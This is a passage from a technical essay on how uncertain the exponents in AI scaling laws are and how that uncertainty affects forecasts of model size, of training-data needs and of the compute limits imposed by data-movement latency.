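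Direct fits have a weakness too, because a few runs can shift the exponent, as Chinchilla's own data suggest. Czech and colleagues fitted the loss law to 217 of the rebuilt runs and got exponents from 0.557 to 0.567, depending on how they measured the fitting error, well above the 0.513 that Besiroglu and colleagues found. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped may explain the difference. When they put those runs back, they got α = 0.345 and β = 0.452. Their table lists an exponent of 0.512 for this fit, but β/(α + β) is 0.567, the same as the highest value from Czech and colleagues. If 0.567 is right, 2% of the runs move the exponent by 0.054, three times the standard error of the fit without them.

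There are reasonable arguments for dropping those runs, since they had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and no developer would train a model that way. But the standard error of 0.018 does not include the uncertainty about whether to drop them.

### Other data and other architectures

Since Chinchilla, many teams have measured the exponent on their own data and models. DeepSeek found 0.450 on an early version of its web text and 0.524 on a later one, and attributed the increase to better data. It got 0.578 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues measured 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the dataset is small for the compute DeepSeek used.

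Czech and colleagues also collected exponents from other papers. These are the values from 2025 and 2026 for text and for data that mix text with other material, along with health records. The last column gives the growth in the best model size for a 1,000-fold increase in compute:

| Data | Model | Year | Exponent | Growth in model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | OLMo, transformer | 2025 | 0.458 | 24-fold |
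| Web text | OLMo, hybrid | 2025 | 0.492 | 30-fold |
| Web text | OLMo, recurrent | 2025 | 0.554 | 46-fold |
| Web text | Transformer compared with xLSTM | 2025 | 0.575 | 53-fold |
| Web text | xLSTM, a recurrent design | 2025 | 0.547 | 44-fold |
| Web text | Discrete diffusion | 2025 | 0.589 | 58-fold |
| Health records | Transformer | 2025 | 0.58 | 55-fold |
| Multimodal | Inputs combined early | 2025 | 0.526 | 38-fold |
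| Multimodal | Inputs combined late | 2025 | 0.636 | 81-fold |
| Multimodal | Combined early, sparse | 2025 | 0.361 | 12-fold |
| Audio and text | Transformer | 2026 | 0.367 | 13-fold |
| Text, images and video | Language | 2026 | 0.47 | 26-fold |
| Text, images and video | Vision | 2026 | 0.37 | 13-fold |

The transformer in OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has an exponent of 0.458, while the transformer in the xLSTM study has one of 0.575. Both were trained on web text, yet the gap of 0.117 between them is larger than the gap between architectures within either study. Differences in data, tuning, counting and fitting method evidently matter at least as much as architecture. The fitting method may explain some of the gap, since the OLMo team fitted the loss law directly and the xLSTM team used parabolas.

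Outside text, the exponent varies more. At the low end, an exponent of 0.37 means that most extra compute should go into data, with 1,000 times more compute calling for 78 times more data. At the high end, a 2024 study of protein sequences in the same collection found 0.776 for one type of model. Some of this spread is measurement error. If compute is 6ND, where N is model size and D is the amount of data, the exponents for N and D must add up to 1. They add up to 0.95 in the audio study and 1.10 for the multimodal models that combine inputs late. Errors of 0.05 or more in single exponents would explain these discrepancies, unless those teams counted compute differently.

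An exponent of 0.5 is still a good first guess for a language model. The six web-text values in the table (three from DeepSeek, one from Llama 3 and two tuned values from Porian and colleagues) average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Kaplan's 0.73 is four standard deviations above that average. The studies share methods and sometimes data, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

Estimates of the exponent vary between studies by much more than the published uncertainties suggest. Their standard deviation of 0.05 is nearly three times the standard error from refitting Chinchilla's data, and 50 times the full width of the interval that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for their third method. The spread between studies is more relevant to a forecaster predicting the size of a future model, because the forecaster also has to allow for changes in data, architecture or training recipe.

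Even the narrower uncertainty from Chinchilla's data alone is large at the scale of recent models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at 10^26 FLOP and above, their refit is consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 FLOP, the optimal model could therefore have between 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

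## When the data cannot settle an exponent, is it better to assume one?

The estimates of the compute-optimal exponent came from different experiments, so some disagreement is expected. But even a single set of training runs can be consistent with several exponents, because different curves can fit it almost equally well. A forecaster can either leave the exponent free and accept a wide range of forecasts, or assume a value and get a narrow range that may miss the actual outcome.

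### One dataset, several curves

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how far apart such curves can get. They started from the usual procedure for fitting the loss law, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced. For each training run, it takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed loss. The penalty grows with the square of the difference when the difference is tiny, but only in proportion to it when it is larger, so a few odd runs can't dominate. The fitting loss is the average of these penalties. No formula gives the five constants that minimize it, so an optimizer starts from a guess and adjusts it until the fitting loss stops falling. The optimizer may stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest one, so Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the search from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

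The procedure returns one curve, without showing how much better another curve could be or how many others are nearly as good. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a slower search that shows both. It divides the space of possible constants into boxes. They rewrote the loss law so that the predicted loss rises with every constant, so two opposite corners of a box give the lowest and highest predictions anywhere inside it. If even the most favourable predictions in that range fit the data worse than the best curve found so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on each part. At the end, the best remaining curve is provably within a chosen distance of the optimum.

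Mlodozeniec and Frei illustrate the problem with ten synthetic observations between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2% noise. Two curves come within 1% of the lowest possible fitting loss, but at 300 times the largest compute in the data, they differ 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed these data to be ambiguous, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often it does. The predictions differ less when measured in loss. At that scale, all the curves within 1% of the lowest fitting loss predict a loss between 0.12 and 0.24, a factor of two. When a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute.

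They then used four real datasets, each with 81 to 149 runs: the Chinchilla and Llama 3 runs, and two newer collections called Delphi and DCLM. They fitted the loss law to each in the usual way, from 3,125 starting points, and looked for other curves that fitted at least as well. Among those curves, the compute needed to reach a target loss varied by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. They did not search exhaustively for the extreme curves, so the full ranges could be wider.

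Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. Any curve that fit the data as well as the optimizer's counted as acceptable, so a worse fit let in more curves. The four results had fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the minimum. On the Llama 3 data, a search from 32 starting points happened to find a better fit than the one from 3,125. Mlodozeniec and Frei could not separate this part of the spread from the rest, because an exhaustive search for the extreme predictions of a five-constant law took more computing power than they had.

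Each range covers the curves that fit these particular runs about equally well. It is not a confidence interval, because it ignores how the losses would change if the runs were repeated with different random seeds. We can roughly convert the ranges to standard errors by treating the fit as ordinary least squares. Moving one constant by z standard errors and letting the others adjust then raises the fitting loss by a fraction z²/(n − p), where n is the number of runs and p the number of constants. In the synthetic example, a 1% increase in loss corresponds to about a quarter of a standard error, so a proper 95% interval would probably be much wider than the range given. For the real datasets, a 2% increase corresponds to between one and two standard errors, which is a reasonable allowance for noise. But a 180% increase corresponds to more than ten, so the range for that dataset includes curves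 that the data clearly rule out. The 146-fold figure is therefore not a good estimate of the uncertainty of a well-run fit.

### The floor and the slope

The curves can differ so much because a steeper exponent can make up for a higher floor, as in the invented example. In the notation of the loss law, but with α now the exponent of the whole reducible loss, the slope of the loss curve on logarithmic axes is

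slope = −α·(1 − E/L)

The data near any one scale therefore fix only the product of α and the reducible share of the loss.

Reducible loss is a small share of a language model's total loss, so a small change in the assumed floor takes a large change in the exponent to compensate. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.154 when models are compute-optimal. At Chinchilla's scale, the total loss is 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor and 0.25 is reducible. If the floor were really 1.79, about 6% higher, the reducible loss would be 0.15, and the exponent would have to be 0.256, about two thirds larger, to give the same slope.

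Both curves pass through the same point with the same slope. Reaching a loss of 1.82 takes 70 times Chinchilla's compute on the first curve and about 540 times on the second. The curves differ only in curvature, which shows up only over a wide range of scales. At a tenth of Chinchilla's compute they differ by 0.7%, and at a hundredth by 3.6%. If every run were within a factor of ten of the largest, a little noise would hide the difference.

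Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped this trade-off for a simple one-input law with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.21. The combinations of constants that fit well form a long, curved strip, which they made visible by using a very loose tolerance, about 90 times the minimum fitting loss. The corresponding loss curves diverge beyond the range of the data. Reporting a range for the exponent while holding the floor at its best value measures only the strip's narrow width, so it understates how much the exponent could vary.

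### The type of curve

The synthetic example with the 74.6-fold gap also shows that even a complete set of good fits can miss the true value if they all have the wrong functional form. The true curve has no floor. It is a power law with exponent 0.47 up to about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP and 0.33 beyond that. A fitted curve with a floor can match this bend within the range of the data, as it can match the gentler bend of a mixture of power laws, but the match fails at larger compute. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the true curve gives a loss of 0.045. The fitted curves within 1% of the optimum predict between 0.12 and 0.24, so all of them are too high by a factor of at least 2.7.

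Picking the type of curve that fits best doesn't solve this. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (Rovai, 2026), a preprint about small programs that search for new mathematical identities, compares two curves for the number of rules a program has found after a given number of steps. One is a power law, and the other starts as a power law and then levels off. In all five runs of 500 steps, the levelling-off curve had the better Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

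Rovai then fitted both curves to only the first 100 steps and used them to predict the other 400. The power law was more accurate in all five runs. In the most lopsided run, its typical error was 23 rules, against 504 for the levelling-off curve. Yet the levelling-off curve had the best AIC on the first 100 steps in three of the five runs. The likely explanation is that the programs had barely begun to slow down, so the extra parameter fitted noise and set the ceiling much too low.

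On real data, the more accurate curve differed between two cases. Rovai counted the files added each month to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, and used the first 30 months to predict the next 30. The levelling-off curve was about seven times more accurate than the power law. For commits to a similar but older library, the power law was more accurate by a factor of 67. This is one author's work on growth curves, not on the loss of language models, and the Mathlib result is a bit shaky because the same curve was badly wrong when fitted to all 60 months. The results are still a useful warning against assuming that one curve always predicts better. A test on held-out data at larger scale is better evidence than a close fit, but it covers only the scales that were held out.

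Forecasts of performance on specific tasks also depend on the choice of metric, because it affects the shape of the trend. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, study small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag problems such as false statements or harmful requests. A common score for such a probe is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen problem case above a harmless one. Plotted against model size, this score bends towards its maximum of 1 and seems to level off. One minus the score, which Wu and Wei call the probe error, falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes. They cite earlier work which found that trends in language-model tasks more generally can also look smooth under one metric and abrupt under another. An exponent for task performance is therefore meaningful only for a given metric, and a trend may look unreliable partly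 because of the metric used.

### How small a difference can data detect?

Even with the right type of curve, the data limit how small a difference between exponents can be detected. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (Kirkley, 2026) derives this limit from information theory, so it applies to every method of analysis. In the simplest case, with independent normal noise, the smallest difference detectable at two standard errors is twice the standard error of an ordinary fitted slope, and a more sophisticated estimator can't detect a smaller one.

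In the earlier invented example, five measurements spread over four factors of ten gave an exponent of 0.13 with a standard error of 0.02. The limit is then 0.04, so those data could not have distinguished 0.13 from the assumed 0.10. Repeating all five measurements would lower the limit to 0.028, which is just enough. Spreading five measurements over eight factors of ten would lower it to 0.02, but if the extra range were all at the top, the largest run would need 10,000 times as much compute. Extending the range downward takes little compute, but small models are the ones developers most often tune badly.

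Kirkley's examples come from cities and animals, where rival theories predict exponents that differ by 0.05 to 0.1. For income and population in 381 US metropolitan areas, distinguishing between theories whose exponents differ by 0.05 takes about two decades of annual data with the best possible method, and nearly four with the usual one. With data from a single city, it would take centuries or more. One reason is that a city that is richer than expected for its size tends to stay that way for decades, so fifty annual observations contain much less information than fifty independent ones. Treating them as independent would make the exponent look six times more precise than it is. Successive models from one developer might well have the same problem, because they are built with shared code, data and habits.

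Data on many cities from a single year are even less useful for estimating the exponent. If each city can have its own constant in the power law, they contain no information about the exponent, because a change in the constants can offset any change in the slope. Assuming the same constant for every city produces an estimate, but it is biased if the constant varies with city size. For income in US cities, single-year data give an exponent of 1.071, while following the same cities over time gives 1.013, which is consistent with income being proportional to city size. Kirkley estimates the bias at 0.06, about the size of the disagreement between the theories. A forecaster who fits one line through models from many developers risks the same bias. If the developers with the largest models also have the best training recipes, the line will be too steep.

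### When fixing the exponent helps

If the data can't distinguish between two exponents, assuming one of them may give better forecasts than estimating the exponent. An assumed exponent has no sampling error, but it is biased by the gap between the assumed value and the true one.

For a power law with no floor, assuming an exponent gives a lower expected squared error than fitting one whenever the assumed value is within one standard error of the true value. At logarithmic distance d from the centre of the data, a fitted exponent adds (standard error × d)² to the forecast's expected squared error, and an assumed exponent adds (bias × d)², where bias is the difference between the assumed and true values. Both terms are proportional to d², so the result is the same however far the forecast extends.

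The assumed value's bias can't be measured directly, because the true exponent is unknown and the fitted value is off by about one standard error. On average, the squared gap between the assumed and fitted values equals the squared bias plus the squared standard error. The fitted exponent is therefore the better bet when the gap exceeds √2 standard errors, which is also where AIC starts to favour the extra parameter. In the invented example, the gap is 0.03 and the threshold is 0.028, so the fitted exponent is only slightly the better bet.

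A fitted exponent can be unstable when there are few data points, as Wu and Wei's data show. The error of their main probe falls with model size, with an exponent of 0.22 across all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Fits to only two neighbouring sizes gave exponents from −0.08 to 0.57, while fits to four gave 0.17 to 0.25. With only two sizes, assuming 0.3 would have been better than trusting the worst of those fits. But borrowing an exponent from another family is also risky, since the exponents for the five families ranged from 0.10 to 0.41.

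They directly compared an assumed exponent with a fitted one in another part of their law, which describes how many labelled examples a probe needs. The probe's error starts at 0.5, the same as guessing, and falls towards a floor as the number of labels D grows. For a model with N parameters, the fraction of that drop still remaining is B/(B + D·√N), where B is a fitted constant. The probe therefore needs B/√N labels to get halfway to the floor, a number that falls as N^(−0.5).

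The exponent of 1/2 was originally a measurement. For the seven Qwen2.5 models the fitted value was 0.51, with a standard error of 0.15, and Wu and Wei rounded it. When they applied it to other families, it became an assumption. They also fitted the exponent freely each time, for their main probe, which reads every layer of the model, and for a simpler one that reads a single layer at the last token. These are some of the results for detecting false statements, with 90% intervals:

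| Probe | Model family | Free exponent | Average error with 1/2 | Average error with free exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | Qwen2.5 | 0.51 (0.42–0.58) | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| All layers | Qwen3.5 | 0.64 (0.51–0.77) | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| All layers | OLMo-3 | 0.27 (0.16–0.39) | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| All layers | Gemma-4 | 0.16 (0.05–0.29) | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| All layers | Ministral-3 | 0.11 (0.04–0.18) | 0.015 | 0.011 |
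| Last token | Ministral-3 | 1.40 (1.15–1.60) | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| Last token | Qwen3.5 | 1.48 (1.32–1.61) | 0.027 | 0.012 |

For the all-layer probe, assuming the exponent increases the error of the fit only slightly, even for Ministral-3, where the freely fitted exponent is 0.11. The increase is larger for the last-token probe, and on Qwen3.5 the average error more than doubles. On data left out of the fit, the assumed and free exponents predicted almost equally well. Wu and Wei ran six kinds of test and counted how many predictions came within 0.02 of the measured error. The share was the same for both exponents in five of them, and in the sixth it was 50% for the free exponent and 46% for the assumed one.

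The exponent doesn't seem to matter for predicting the next model up, but it does matter for much larger models. A Ministral-3 model 100 times larger than the ones tested would need a tenth as many labels if the exponent is 1/2, and about 60% as many if it is 0.11.

The interval for Ministral-3 also overstates the evidence against 1/2, because it reflects only the variation between repeated trainings of the probe on the same three models. For Qwen2.5, an interval of this kind implies a standard error of about 0.05, while the scatter of the seven models around their line gives 0.15. The Ministral-3 models span less than a fivefold range of sizes. If they scatter around their line as much as the Qwen2.5 models do, the standard error is about 0.6, and 0.11 is well within one standard error of 1/2. An error that large would also help explain how the same three models could give 0.11 with one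 probe and 1.40 with another.

Fixing the exponent was probably sensible for these families, because three or four models provide little information about it. It would be a bad choice for a forecast that depends on where the exponent lies between 0.1 and 0.6, since values in that range fit the data almost equally well.

### Exponents from theory

An assumed exponent is more convincing if there is a reason for it. General learning theory gave exponents of −0.5 or −1, but Hestness and colleagues found that these were too steep. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for training data from measurable properties of the text.

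Their argument starts from the fact that earlier words help to predict the next one. Knowing more of them reduces the remaining uncertainty, and the part that further context could still remove shrinks as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens. But a model can use a token n places back only if its training data reveal the connection. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β), and the sampling noise in a dataset of P tokens is about P^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives the furthest distance at which the model can learn anything:

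n* = P^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the reducible loss is the uncertainty remaining at n*. This loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), and therefore to P^(−γ/(2β)). This predicts an exponent of γ/(2β) without fitting a curve of loss against data.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β in two collections of text. In TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. In WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained small language models on different amounts of each and measured the exponents directly. On WikiText, the measured range overlapped with the prediction for all eight points they could use. On TinyStories, it overlapped for up to 10 of the first 12.

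The match is impressive for a formula with no adjustable parameters, and much closer than the older theory got, but it is less precise than it may look. At an exponent of 0.141, halving the reducible loss takes about 136 times the data. If the exponent is one standard error higher, it takes 65 times the data, and if it is one standard error lower, about 390 times.

The derivation also needs an empirical estimate of γ. Counting long sequences directly is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues trained language models and measured how their loss fell with context length. They fitted that fall as a pure power law, so a floor in the loss could distort γ in the same way that it distorts other exponents. The models also had so little data that they could use only a few tens of tokens of context. In WikiText the correlations decay at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond that,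 and the prediction uses the first rate. According to the theory, the exponent should therefore change once there is enough data to learn the longer correlations. Developers now train on trillions of tokens with very long contexts, and it is not yet known whether the formula holds at that scale.

The theoretical exponent would count as assumed in a forecast, but it has an advantage over most exponents chosen by convention because it comes with an error bar and an explanation of when it should fail.

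### A prior instead of a fixed value

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between a fixed exponent and a free one. Bayesian statistics allows a compromise, in which the conventional value is the centre of a prior, a probability distribution that describes what was believed before seeing the data. If the prior is normal with mean a₀ and standard deviation τ, and the data give an estimate â with standard error s, the combined estimate is

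a = (1 − w)·a₀ + w·â, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Its standard deviation is s·√w. Fixing the exponent corresponds to τ = 0, and leaving it free corresponds to an infinitely wide prior. In the invented example, where the break-even exponent is 0.108, a prior centred on the assumed 0.10 gives these chances of meeting the eight-year target:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Combined exponent | Chance of meeting the target |
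|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed at 0.10) | 0.100 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.106 ± 0.009 | 43% |
| 0.02 | 0.115 ± 0.014 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.126 ± 0.019 | 84% |
| No prior | 0.130 ± 0.020 | 87% |

Adding even a small uncertainty to the first forecaster's assumed exponent changes the answer from a definite no to a 43% chance. The answer then depends on the width of the prior, which many forecasters would have to guess. Where comparable measurements exist, their spread is a better guide. For the compute-optimal exponent of language models, estimates from the web-text studies had an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so a prior of about 0.5 ± 0.05 would be reasonable. When nobody has measured anything comparable, a narrow prior is hard to justify.

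The standard error of the data matters just as much. For the all-layer probe on Ministral-3, with a prior of 0.5 ± 0.2, the combined exponent is 0.13 if we use the published interval, which covers only repeated trainings. It is 0.46 if we use the standard error of 0.6 that the scatter between models suggests. If a forecaster understates the noise in the data, a prior won't correct for it.

A prior should also come from different data than the fit. The value 1/2 came from the seven Qwen2.5 models, so using it as the prior for Qwen2.5 would count them twice. This mistake is easy to make because people often copy conventions without noting their origin. If the scaling law includes a floor, the floor needs a prior too, because a prior on the exponent alone can determine the fitted floor without anyone noticing.

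One good experiment can correct most of the error in a conventional value if the prior is wide enough. In 2022 the conventional exponent for the growth of model size with compute was 0.73, from Kaplan and colleagues. Combining a prior centered on that value with the refitted Chinchilla estimate of 0.513 ± 0.018 gives 0.54 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.05, but 0.68 if it is 0.01.

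## Does the predicted ceiling on training runs depend on an assumed exponent?

In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph forecast two limits on three-month training runs. Data movement starts to waste hardware near 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and a run above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP could not finish in time. Both limits depend on how fast batch size can grow with model size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used the derived exponent of 1/3, but another team had published a measured value of 0.47 only days before their paper came out. Using that team's scaling law instead changes both limits substantially, though only part of the change comes from the exponent.

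### Why a run can run out of time

Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. Within a step, the data must also pass through the model's layers in order, then back through them to work out the corrections. More GPUs can share the work inside a layer, but they can't start a layer until the previous one is finished.

Each of these operations takes a minimum time, however many GPUs share it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, an Nvidia GPU, and allowed 9 microseconds to cover communication between GPUs as well. This latency is negligible today, because a typical multiplication in a large training run takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. It matters when a run needs so many steps that each one has to be extremely short.

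At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters and B tokens per batch needs 20N/B steps. Each step involves two matrix multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the paper, gives the resulting limit as

N ≤ t_train·B / (80·n_layer·t_latency)

where t_train is the length of the run, n_layer is the number of layers and t_latency is the minimum time per multiplication. With 120 layers and 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months have room for about 1.8 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can see 7.3 × 10^15 tokens, enough for about 365 trillion parameters. Epoch AI rounds this to 400 trillion, which corresponds to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

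### How the exponents enter

That calculation uses the batch size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, for a model thousands of times larger. In practice both batch size and depth would grow. Suppose that batch size grows as N^b and depth as N^l, starting from a reference model with N₀ parameters. Let H be the headroom, meaning how many times larger than N₀ the model could be if batch size and depth stayed fixed. The inequality then becomes

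N/N₀ ≤ H·(N/N₀)^(b − l)

Collecting the powers of N/N₀ on the left gives the largest feasible model:

N/N₀ = H^(1/(1 − b + l))

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a reference run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with 4 million tokens per batch and 100 layers. A compute-optimal model for that budget has about 50 billion parameters, and the headroom is about 8,800. They set l to 0.27. The table shows what different values of b then imply:

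| Batch size grows as | Power of the headroom | Largest model (parameters) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.79 | 64 trillion | 5 × 10^29 |
| N^(1/3), derived | 1.07 | 810 trillion | 8 × 10^31 |
| N^0.47, measured | 1.25 | 4,200 trillion | 2 × 10^33 |
| N^0.65, from DeepSeek | 1.62 | 130,000 trillion | 2 × 10^36 |

The published limit of 2 × 10^31 FLOP is calculated by setting b equal to l, so that growth in batch size and growth in depth cancel. They nearly cancel when b is 1/3 and l is 0.27. Raising b from 1/3 to 0.47 raises the limit 27-fold, which is equivalent to 2.3 years of growth in training compute at 4.2-fold a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better hardware to cut latency by a factor of ten at most, which would raise the limit about 100-fold.

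The ceiling in the last row is so high that it hardly limits anything. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get 3 × 10^36 FLOP for this case, and point out that such a run would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Any plausible exponent gives a ceiling, since the ceiling disappears only if b is at least 1 + l, or 1.27 here. But how high it is remains very uncertain, because near b = 1/3 an increase of 0.1 in b raises it about tenfold.

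### What the measurements found

Larger batches cut the number of steps because averaging over more tokens gives a less noisy estimate of the correction. Beyond the critical batch size, the estimate is good enough that adding more tokens improves it little.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured the critical batch size directly on models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each model, they set a target loss and counted the steps needed to reach it at different batch sizes. Doubling a small batch halves the number of steps. They defined the critical batch size as the batch size at which training takes 20% more steps than this rule predicts. When model and data grew together, the critical batch size scaled as N^0.47, where N is the number of parameters.

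They then varied model size and the amount of data separately. With the data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew as N^0.087, where N is the number of parameters, so a model 14 times larger could use a batch only 26% larger. When they instead fixed the model at 302 million parameters, the critical batch size grew as D^0.47, where D is the number of tokens, so 14 times as much data allowed a batch about 3.5 times larger.

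The exponent of 1/3 rests on the critical batch size being inversely proportional to reducible loss, which is hard to reconcile with these two experiments. The target loss fell by about the same amount in both, from 3.37 to 3.06 when the model grew and from 3.27 to 2.94 when the data grew. If the critical batch size depended only on loss, it should have increased by similar factors in both. A relation with loss can still hold when model and data grow together, but an exponent of 0.47 would make the critical batch size grow as roughly the 1.4th power of the inverse reducible loss, instead of in inverse proportion to reducible loss.

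Later work mostly supports the finding that the critical batch size depends on data. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) used a different training set-up, with 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter, and also found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the amount of data and does not depend on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that the number of steps needed to reach a target loss at a given batch size hardly changes with model size but does change with data.

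The value of 0.47 is less certain. If the critical batch size is a power law in both model size and data, the exponents from the two separate experiments should add up to 0.47, the exponent for growing both together, but they add up to 0.56. Using 0.56 would raise the latency limit another 16-fold.

Extrapolation is a bigger problem. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the fitted law to choose batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, staying 20% below the predicted critical value to be safe. The longest of these runs used about six times more data than the largest runs of Zhang and colleagues, which seems a reasonable extrapolation. But a compute-optimal run of 3 × 10^30 FLOP would use over 100,000 times more data than Zhang and colleagues did. Over that range, an error of 0.05 in the exponent changes the batch size by a factor of 1.8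 and the compute limit by at least a factor of three.

Some evidence also suggests that the critical batch size might stop growing. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training from each checkpoint with several batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one that didn't noticeably raise the loss after 2 billion tokens. It started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models.

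If 17 million tokens were a permanent maximum, b would eventually fall to zero and the latency limit would be about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, lower than the published limit. I would not put much weight on that figure, because by Merrill and colleagues' reading, the value for the smaller model still doubled between 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. They say it is unclear whether their curve is compatible with a critical batch size that grows roughly as the square root of the data.

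They also tested the gradient noise scale, a measure of how much the corrections vary between training examples. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat it as equal to the critical batch size. In the OLMo models it was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size, and in the larger model it didn't follow the same trend.

DeepSeek's much higher exponent is probably not a good substitute. DeepSeek found that batch size should grow as compute to the power 0.33, which is N^0.65 for compute-optimal models. But this law describes the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes this from the critical batch size, which describes a trade-off between speed and efficiency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also note that many of DeepSeek's models were trained on more data than is compute-optimal, and they consider a forecast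 based on this exponent rather optimistic.

Even the critical batch size is not a hard limit, because a developer can exceed it by training on more tokens. Bergsma and colleagues found that a standard formula for this trade-off fits their runs well. By that formula, raising the number of tokens from 1.2 times the minimum to twice the minimum cuts the number of steps by a factor of three. A developer short of time but not money might accept the extra cost.

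### The depth exponent

Since the limit depends only on the difference between b and l, an error in the depth exponent matters as much as one in the batch exponent. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how depth should grow, so they fitted a line to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained. This gave l = 0.27, and the line fits well, with an R² of 94.7%.

But the fit describes only the depths that Hoffmann and colleagues chose for their models. They never tested whether those depths were optimal, and Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence at best. At 400 trillion parameters, the fitted line gives about 770 layers, and nobody knows how much worse a model of that size with 100 wider layers would be.

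If depth could stay constant while batch size grew as N^(1/3), the latency limit would rise from 8 × 10^31 to 2 × 10^35 FLOP, a larger increase than the one from raising b from 1/3 to 0.47. One small comparison suggests that depth may be less necessary than the fitted line implies. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a 151-million-parameter model fourfold in two ways, by doubling its width and by quadrupling its depth. The wide version reached a loss of 2.92 and the deep one 2.94, and both could use equally large batches. The comparison covers only a fourfold change in size, so it can't show that depth could stay constant over a change of several thousandfold.

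### Where the forecast stands

The lower limit, where GPUs start to sit idle, would arrive years before the latency limit. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory reads and writes. When developers split a multiplication among more GPUs, each GPU does less arithmetic for every number it moves. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter, so at some point the GPUs wait for data. Larger batches delay this by keeping the pieces large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the lower limit where hardware use falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

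Epoch AI reran the full model with the batch size law from Zhang and colleagues, and the limit rose 150-fold, from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, training runs would reach the new limit 3.5 years later than the original one. With DeepSeek's law, the limit rose to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which training runs would reach 8.3 years later than the original.

Only part of the 3.5 years comes from the exponent. The law Epoch AI used, B = 17.75·D^0.47, also gives a larger batch for the reference run, 7.7 million tokens compared with 4.2 million in the original model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a simplified formula for the limit, in which compute depends on the square of batch size divided by depth. By that formula, the new exponent alone raises the limit about eightfold, which accounts for 1.4 years, and the larger starting batch raises it almost another fivefold.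 The remaining factor of about four comes from effects that only the full model includes.

The law's coefficient is also uncertain. For the 302-million-parameter model, Bergsma and colleagues quote it as 22.91 instead of 17.75. Using the higher value would nearly double the simplified limit again, even with the same exponent.

To turn these limits into dates, a forecaster also needs to know how large training runs are now. Epoch AI estimated the largest known model in 2024 at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and expected runs to reach 2 × 10^28 in around three years. But at 4.2-fold growth a year, that 400-fold increase would take 4.2 years, until early 2029. Runs would reach the revised limit of 3 × 10^30 in the middle of 2032. If the trend has continued since late 2024, the largest run in October 2026 would be about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1/25 of the original limit. This figure is a projection, so the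 forecast has not yet been properly tested.

The measured law also makes cost, rather than data movement, the first obstacle to larger training runs, unless computing becomes much cheaper. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. At those prices, a run at the original limit would cost over $20 billion, which a very large company could conceivably pay, while a run at the revised limit would cost over $3 trillion.

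## Do forecasts of advanced AI change when the exponent is replaced?

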